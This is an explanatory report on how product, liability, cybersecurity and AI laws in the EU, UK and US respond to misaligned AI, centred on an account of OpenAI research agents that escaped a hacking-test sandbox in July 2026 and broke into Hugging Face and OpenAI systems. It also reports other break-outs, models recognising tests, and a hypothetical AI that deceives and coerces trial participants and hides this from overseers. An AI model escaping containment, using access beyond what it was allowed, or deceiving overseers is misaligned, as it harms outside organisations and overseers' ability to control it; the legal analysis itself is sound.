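States have tried other approaches. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass, would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone other than its user through conduct that would be negligent or unlawful in a human. Victims would not have had to identify a defect, which would be a great help in cases of misalignment.

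California has enacted a narrower rule, AB 316. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove their case, and the company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

### Recalls for bad driving

Car regulators have more experience than anyone else of recalling software because of how it behaves. American law recognises defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts. In a 1975 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying their engineering cause. This precedent is useful for AI because its failures are often much easier to document than to explain.

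Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. The second car repeated the first one's mistake because it had the same software. Waymo corrected all 444 cars with a software update.

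Some behaviour is harder to correct. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Officials in Austin had reported further violations after the company said it had fixed the problem. In late 2026 Waymo issued two recalls on the same day and did not yet have a fix for one of them, according to the motoring website Carscoops. American law requires a manufacturer to notify the regulator within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, even if it has no remedy. A similar rule for frontier AI would require developers to disclose a dangerous tendency even if they did not yet know how to remove it.

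These recalls mostly concern malfunctions. The car that hit the pickup was steering to avoid it, as Waymo intended, but made a bad prediction. A misaligned car would have learned to cross a junction dangerously because doing so shortened the trip. The regulator could recall either car on the same evidence. That evidence exists because companies must report crashes involving driverless cars and a crash on a public road is hard to hide. By contrast, a coding agent that copies a password may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

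In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software, finding a defective design and a failure to warn. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. The case was about misplaced trust in the software, and the closest equivalent for AI agents is a user who approves an agent's actions without reading them.

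No American agency has comparable power over chatbots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of many household goods, but the 1972 law that created it defines a consumer product as an "article", which suggests a physical object. Software inside such an object is easier to cover. When Peloton recalled a treadmill in 2021 after a child's death, it also changed the software so that the machine locked itself after use. The Commission could probably treat a talking toy in the same way, at least if the danger was physical injury. Its legal case for regulating an app sold without hardware would be much weaker.

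The US Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including those involving software. It can act against a company that makes false claims about its chatbot's safety. But a company that openly admits its model might misbehave has not deceived anyone, so the agency would have to show that selling the model was unfair.

### Can a court halt frontier development?

State officials have begun to ask courts for more than compensation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on children and its alleged help to school shooters. In September, the state asked a court in Highlands County to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*,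 2026). After Florida filed the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, which went much further than any court order had.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They accuse the company of harming children and misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Most of the alleged deception is by the company, but the states also allege that rogue models lied to users and hacked other companies (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI points to its protections for children and says it is reviewing misaligned models.

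The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. This remedy addresses misalignment directly, but a judge would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it, and a model may recognise the existing tests.

Public Citizen and three other non-profit organisations filed the broadest lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". This is close to a definition of misalignment, and closer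 than anything in the other cases.

The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, lists the five practices it attacks:

- Letting AI improve itself in repeated cycles
- Building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
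- Deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- Deploying AI that breaks into outsiders' computers
- Deploying AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The first two can take place entirely inside a company. The Unfair Competition Law applies to business practices and does not require a sale, so it could cover internal deployment, which EU product law mostly does not cover. A court can also order a company to stop a practice before it causes a disaster.

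One of several legal obstacles for the plaintiffs is that private parties can sue under this law only if the practice has cost them money or property. Swenson reports that the four organisations say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the organisations have a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

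The plaintiffs also have to show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. No California statute expressly bans building a more capable model, so they rely partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it decades earlier despite knowing the danger. Lead had poisoned many children by then, whereas the worst harms in the AI complaint have not happened, though it also describes cyberattacks that have.

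Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to order a halt to frontier AI at five companies. California courts can decline to issue an order that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, and a halt would raise very large questions of that kind. The judge would also need to define a frontier model and supervise compliance, perhaps for years, while developers elsewhere continued their work. A narrower order, such as a ban on running agents with open internet access until the company can contain them, would be easier to justify and enforce. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

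### The United Kingdom

Britain still relies mainly on older product laws. Its security rules for connected devices, in force since April 2024, require manufacturers to avoid shared default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws and say how long they will supply updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These rules mainly concern consumer hardware, such as smart speakers and doorbells. They do not require anyone to limit what an AI agent can do, so a manufacturer can comply while selling a device whose model regularly goes beyond its instructions.

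The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 could lead to stricter rules. It lets ministers regulate products to reduce risks to health, safety and property, and they can choose to follow changes in EU law. The Act creates few duties itself, so its effect depends on the regulations ministers make. Because it defines a product as a tangible item, those regulations could cover the software in a household robot, but probably not a chatbot that people use through a browser.

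Injured people rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987 for compensation, which implemented the EU's old directive. The Act covers "goods" and electricity, but it is uncertain whether a downloaded program counts as goods. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, partly to consider how it should apply to software and AI. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. In a separate discussion paper, it raised the possibility that nobody would be liable for some harm caused by autonomous AI.

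To claim compensation under current UK product liability law, a woman whose desktop AI agent deleted her family photographs would first have to persuade a court that the agent counts as goods. She would then have to show that lost data counts as damaged property and that her loss exceeded £275, the minimum for a property claim.

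## Which laws applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

When misaligned OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of the laws on product safety, cybersecurity and liability did not apply. The agents mainly used a model that OpenAI never released, the victim was a company, and several of the newest legal duties had not yet taken effect. The AI Act may have applied, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers harm that begins in a test.

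### What the agents did

OpenAI describes two models in its August technical report. A research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release it, and only a few employees used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also exists in a commercial version.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems.

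On 8 July, agents began to escape through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. Once online, they worked out that Hugging Face might host material that would help them with the test. They logged in with credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's server processes, copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and gained administrator access to several clusters of machines. They went from the first process to that level of access in less than 13 hours.

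The agents also did damage at OpenAI. In late June, agents took control of the package service, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. On 19 July, other agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. It had taken OpenAI 12 days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The delay matters legally because most reporting deadlines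 start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face. This was misalignment, because no attacker was directing the agents and they pursued their task in a way OpenAI did not intend. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI draws lessons for alignment as well as security, including that persistence can make misalignment worse.

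### Other break-outs in 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, recalls that Anthropic's Claude also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, add that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox.

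In another case, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. OpenAI's agents also turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

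These events are not especially rare. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside researchers and companies have since disclosed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned about such incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already require companies to report incidents, so this pattern suggests that the reporting duties have gaps.

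### Who must report what, and when?

EU law has at least six reporting duties that an AI incident could trigger.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaw | The flawed product's manufacturer | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
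| Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident | The affected product's manufacturer | An incident with a severe effect on the product's security, whoever caused it | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | The model's provider | One of the listed serious harms | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code of practice |
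| AI Act: high-risk systems | The system's provider | The same harms | 15 days at most, ten for a death, two for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| NIS 2 Directive | Operators of important services, such as cloud providers | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month later |
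| General Product Safety Regulation | The product's manufacturer | An accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health | Without undue delay |

The reports go to different bodies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report to a national cybersecurity response team and ENISA through a single platform. Providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to a market surveillance authority. Operators report to a national response team or another authority that their member state chooses. If an incident exposes personal data, data-protection law may require another report within 72 hours.

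The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, two months after the break-in, and also cover products that were already on sale. But the Act's provisions on market surveillance and fines do not apply until December 2027, so authorities have few ways to enforce the reporting duties for the first 15 months. The AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems will cover almost nothing until the postponed rules for those systems start, also in December 2027.

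### When is an AI agent a "malicious actor"?

Of these duties, only the one for flaws that someone is already exploiting expressly requires a "malicious actor", a term the Cyber Resilience Act does not define. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited several flaws in the package service, which is a JFrog product. Had the duty been in force, it would have fallen on JFrog as the maker of the flawed software and required nothing of OpenAI.

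JFrog would have had to decide whether the agents were malicious. They entered systems without permission, which looks malicious from outside, but OpenAI did not want them to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is also unclear whether "actor" can mean software or only the person or company behind it.

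In practice, whether a manufacturer reports an attack can depend on who discovers it. A manufacturer that finds an unknown intruder in a customer's system will normally suspect a criminal and send the 24-hour warning before it learns the motive. But OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July about one of the flaws its agents had exploited. A manufacturer in that position knows from the start that no criminal was involved, so it could argue that it has nothing to report, even though the flaw is just as dangerous for its other customers.

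The recitals give this argument some support because they exempt flaws that people find without malicious intent through good-faith security testing. But the exemption is for testing meant to make the system's owner and users safer. The agents were not examining JFrog's software for that purpose, so a manufacturer that relied on the exemption would be taking a risk.

The duty to report severe incidents avoids this problem. According to the recitals, it covers incidents that affect how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product, if this could increase the risk to users. It might therefore have applied to OpenAI because of the damage to its own systems. If agents with administrator access could have altered software that customers install, OpenAI might have had to send a warning within 24 hours, even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face. OpenAI's finding that its products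 were unaffected would not rule this out, because the duty also covers incidents that are capable of affecting them.

NIS 2 also treats the attacker's motive more sensibly. The directive itself does not require malice. For cloud providers, a 2024 EU regulation defines which incidents are significant, and one criterion is that a "suspectedly malicious" action has compromised the service's data. A victim can meet that criterion without knowing who attacked it. Hugging Face had good reason to suspect a criminal until OpenAI called on 20 July, and it had already gone to law enforcement. If it had known from the start that the intruder was someone's test that had got out of control, this criterion would have been harder to apply, though the incident might have met another.

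### The July facts under each law

The table applies each law as it stood in July, unless it mentions a later date.

| Law | Was a product, model or company in scope? | Was there a reportable event? | Did an authority have power? | Could Hugging Face recover its loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No. OpenAI was using the agents itself. | No. The duty had not started. | No | No. The Act gives no right to damages. |
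| General Product Safety Regulation | No. The agents were not a consumer product. | No. Nobody was hurt. | No | No. It gives no right to damages. |
| Market Surveillance Regulation | No. There was no product to check. | It has no such duty. | No | No. It gives no right to damages. |
| Product liability rules | No. OpenAI had not supplied the agents. | They have no such duty. | Only courts apply them. | No. They do not cover a company's commercial losses. |
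| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Disputed, because of the testing exclusion | Disputed, because of the listed harms | Yes, if the Act applies, with fines from 2 August | No. The Act gives no right to damages. |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | No | No | No | No. The Act gives no right to damages. |
| NIS 2 Directive | Probably, as regards Hugging Face | Probably, for Hugging Face | Yes, over Hugging Face | No. It gives no right to damages. |

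NIS 2 is therefore the EU law that most clearly applied, and it put the duties on Hugging Face, the victim. The company has an office in Paris and is probably a large enough cloud provider to be covered. An authority could reasonably ask whether Hugging Face had protected its servers well enough, since the agents got in partly through flaws in its systems, but the answer would not make OpenAI's next test any safer.

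Individual users of Hugging Face would have had no better claim than the company. The agents copied private data, including a file from one user's account, but there is no sign that they destroyed any. Even the new Product Liability Directive would therefore not have helped the users.

Whether the AI Act required a report depends partly on what harm the break-in caused. Fischer and Presta say the break-in was arguably not a "serious incident", because it caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

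OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, so if the code covered this incident, the report was due by 25 July. But the code cannot extend the AI Act to models the Act does not cover.

### Does the testing exclusion apply?

The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exclusion probably puts the break-in outside the Act's reporting rules. The Act's text supports him, because it defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had planned no such test and was measuring a prototype in an environment it had built for that purpose.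 On this view, an escape during a laboratory test is an accident and does not turn the test into a real-world one.

The opposing argument is that the exclusion covers the test but not an attack on someone else's servers. Legislators presumably kept real-world testing within the Act because it can affect outsiders. An uncontrolled escape is worse for them than a planned trial, so it would be odd for the Act to cover only the trial. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the law, since it is unclear how the exclusion applies when a model leaves a supposedly contained environment and affects real systems.

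The Commission has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of "testing". GPT-5.6 also took part in the break-in. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. If GPT-5.6 was on the EU market by then, OpenAI already had duties for that model under Article 55, including for risks from its development. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special configuration with fewer safeguards, but Article 55 applies to the model, and switching off safeguards does not obviously make it a different model.

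OpenAI could also point out that GPT-5.6 played a small part. The Commission would then have to argue that the duties for a released model extend to a company's research more generally. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Slightly different facts could have changed the answer for this incident, even if the behaviour that worries safety researchers had been much the same. If the research model had acted alone, the AI Office would have lost its best basis for connecting the incident to a model on the market. If the agents had found their answers without compromising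 anyone's production systems, there would have been even less harm to report.

The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, so OpenAI could also object that a fine for what happened in July would punish it retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date.

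### What if a released agent did the same today?

Suppose a software firm in Lyon installs a commercial coding agent this month, and the agent breaks into Hugging Face to find the solution to a programming problem.

The AI Act's testing exclusion would no longer matter. If the agent used a model with systemic risk, its developer would have all the duties in Article 55, and the Commission could fine it for assessing the risk badly. The developer could still dispute whether the break-in was a serious incident, because the definition would depend on the same list of harms.

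The agent would also be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and its manufacturer would already have reporting duties. But these duties were designed for products that come under attack, so they concern the security of the product itself. If the agent disabled protections on the Lyon firm's computers or installed attack software there, its manufacturer would probably have to report a severe incident. If the agent attacked only Hugging Face, the manufacturer could argue that its own product's security was unaffected and that it had nothing to report.

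Until December 2027, no authority could use the Cyber Resilience Act to order a fix. After that, repeated break-ins could well amount to a significant cybersecurity risk, and an authority could require the manufacturer to withdraw the agent or restrict its access.

Only individuals would be better able to claim compensation. If the developer released the agent after 8 December and it destroyed someone's private files on Hugging Face, that person could claim under the new Product Liability Directive. Hugging Face would still have to claim under other law, for example by arguing that the developer or the Lyon firm had been careless. Hugging Face's duties under NIS 2 would not change.

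OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the July behaviour as unsafe. If so, EU law is strictest about agents that are already better guarded and has the fewest rules for those that developers run with their safeguards off.

### What has the EU done?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but this was not a concession that the AI Act applied. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Reporting can therefore be a sensible precaution even for a company that believes the testing exclusion protects it.

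OpenAI did not take the same precaution with the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Euractiv wrote in September that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed late. The Next Web also notes that nobody has shown measurable harm from the incident, so it is hard to say which deadline would have applied.

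The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before its enforcement powers began. By early September it had sent its first requests for information under the AI Act, but it did not name the recipients. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

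The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. It also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

These requests have legal force even while the companies dispute how far the Act covers the incidents. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own". The Commission could therefore learn a lot about a company's internal testing without first winning the argument over the exclusion. However, a company could challenge a request it considered outside the Act.

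The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by early December, though some journalists already describe the matter as an investigation. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

### American inquiries and a lawsuit

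According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a break-out. GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold in the state's law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from the start of 2027. But Fischer and Presta point out that both laws define a reportable incident in essentially the same way as California's, and that no break-out so far has clearly met the definition.

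A bill in Congress has a similar gap to the EU's AI Act. A Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. They would also have to report certain events, such as a loss of control, but only if these happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents escaped during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that even this bill would not have required a report. Its drafters finished the text before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were involved.

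A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida have opened inquiries that cover the incident. They can use existing general powers over business conduct, which do not depend on whether OpenAI had put a product on the market.

On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing them to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission". LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

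According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The law helps LASST, but it does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The federal hacking law presents a similar problem, because it requires proof that someone intended to access a computer without permission.

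LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of the affected system or data sue for compensation. Hugging Face would fit that description much better than LASST, but it is not the plaintiff.

### Does "rogue agent" let managers off?

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's behaviour results from human decisions, and that investigators should begin with what the company's managers knew and did. In their view, beginning with the model's behaviour helps the company to present the incident as novel and unforeseeable.

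OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of evidence:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, and shut it down.
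- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents began their next escape the following day.

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first of these warnings and 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down the last running copy of the research model's family. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that 700 took part in the intrusion. They also note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

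OpenAI responded to some of the warnings before it resumed testing by blocking the flaws it had found and removing a shared password, but the agents then escaped through a different flaw. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. This makes the decision to resume look less reckless, but it is a weak defence, because a company that runs hacking tests without its usual safeguards should make sure such warnings reach the people in charge.

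The objection matters most in cases that depend on fault. To show that OpenAI acted knowingly, LASST would do better to focus on the decisions of 27 June and 7 July than on the agents' behaviour on 11 July. The choice of words would matter less under strict product liability. Reporting duties differ from both, because a regulator needs to hear about dangerous behaviour whether or not a manager was to blame.

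But Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they treat misalignment as a distraction from these decisions. A perfect sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the research model would still have been inclined to break out. Anyone who later ran that model, or another trained the same way, with weaker barriers would have faced the same danger without knowing it. An investigation that looked only at OpenAI's managers could recommend better sandboxes and miss the model's inclination to break out of them.

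They also write that there is no evidence that the agents were beyond human control. OpenAI did shut them down, which supports this, but it took until 29 July to find the last copy, nine days after it had linked its models to the attack.

Nearly all the public evidence about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour, but METR acknowledged that their report did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation. Outsiders may therefore learn little more about the managers' decisions unless the AI Office or an American investigator publishes its findings.

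## Can the threat of damages prevent rare, very large harms?

Damages compensate victims, and the threat of having to pay them can also prevent accidents. Suppose a developer expects its agent to cause €100 million of harm a year, and the law makes the developer pay for all of it. The first €10 million of extra testing would cut the harm by €40 million, the second by €15 million and the third by only €5 million. A developer that wants to save money will spend €20 million and stop. Society should want the same, because further testing would cost more than it saves.

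An externality is harm that a firm causes to outsiders but does not pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers this the core problem of frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He favours tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, partly because officials do not need to know how to make a model safe. The developer has to work that out, and it saves money whenever it finds a precaution that no regulator has thought of. He thinks a tax would work less well for AI risk than for carbon dioxide, because nobody can measure how much risk a model adds.

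RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, whose findings *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces, concludes that developers already face considerable liability under American law, especially if they skip safety practices common in the industry. Courts treat such practices as strong evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a careful developer can raise the standard for its rivals. But the study also finds that a developer can lose no more than its total assets, and that some developers may ignore serious risks because of their unusual beliefs.

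### A trillion-euro harm and a smaller company

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is €1 billion a year. If the developer is worth €100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected payment is only €100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

A safeguard that halved the risk would save society €500 million a year but save the developer only €50 million, because bankruptcy limits the damages it would pay. This limit applies even though the EU's Product Liability Directive sets no cap. If the safeguard cost €200 million, the developer would lose money by installing it. Making it easier for victims to win in court would not change this, because the developer already stands to lose everything.

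The problem is smaller for a company like Alphabet, Google's owner, whose shares are worth trillions of dollars. But much of that value could disappear after a disaster on this scale, before any court ordered the company to pay damages.

In the worst cases there would be no lawsuit, because nobody would survive to bring one or the courts would have stopped working. Other harms are hard to trace. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that a developer can log how people use a model on its own service, while victims of a cyberattack may never prove which downloaded model the attacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release its model for download, which is the riskier choice. Weil gives an example in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system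 causes an accident for which no court would hold Meta liable.

Harm may also appear years later, after the managers responsible have sold their shares or the company has closed. If it crosses borders, victims may need a foreign court to enforce their award. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that research on responsible AI has focused far more on preventing harm than on compensating for it, particularly when the harm is international.

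Competition makes this worse. The developer might be able to earn an extra €500 million by releasing its model before a rival, but double the yearly risk to 0.2% by doing so. The expected harm would then rise by €1 billion but the developer's expected payment by only €100 million, so it would still gain from releasing early. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim might race even faster, since only a very large success could save it.

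### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, to reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

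*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate.
- CP is this victim's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury would halve that risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
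- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

The last two terms make damages largest for the most revealing accidents. Without them, a developer might train its system to avoid small, embarrassing failures without reducing the greater danger.

The award must also be larger if the smaller accident was itself unlikely. Suppose the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong. The expected ordinary damages, CT, would then be $1 million, and the formula would give total punitive damages of $20 billion. Weil's explanation is ambiguous, because he also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done, which would keep the total at $2 billion. Under that second reading, the developer would expect to pay only a tenth of what it should.

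This correction limits what the proposal can achieve. The €100 billion developer causes €1 billion of expected harm a year. If a revealing accident happens on average once in ten years, an award of €10 billion is enough. If it happens once in 100 years, the award must be €100 billion, which is everything the company has. On these figures, the proposal fully works only if revealing accidents are at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face looks like a revealing accident, but a misaligned model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would cause none. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his framework would not work well if developers expect revealing accidents to be rare.

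Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate whether the model is capable of it and, if so, how likely it would be to do it. The sum would be a minimum, since the list will be incomplete. The jury would have to judge the risk as it reasonably appeared when the developer made its decision, which is hard for people who already know the model failed.

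Jury errors in setting damages reduce the average payment even when the errors are random. When an award is far too high, bankruptcy stops the victims from collecting it in full, but nothing corrects an award that is far too low. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not consistently err in one direction. That would be true if developers could pay any award.

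The legal obstacles are considerable. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. Most European legal systems do not award punitive damages in such cases.

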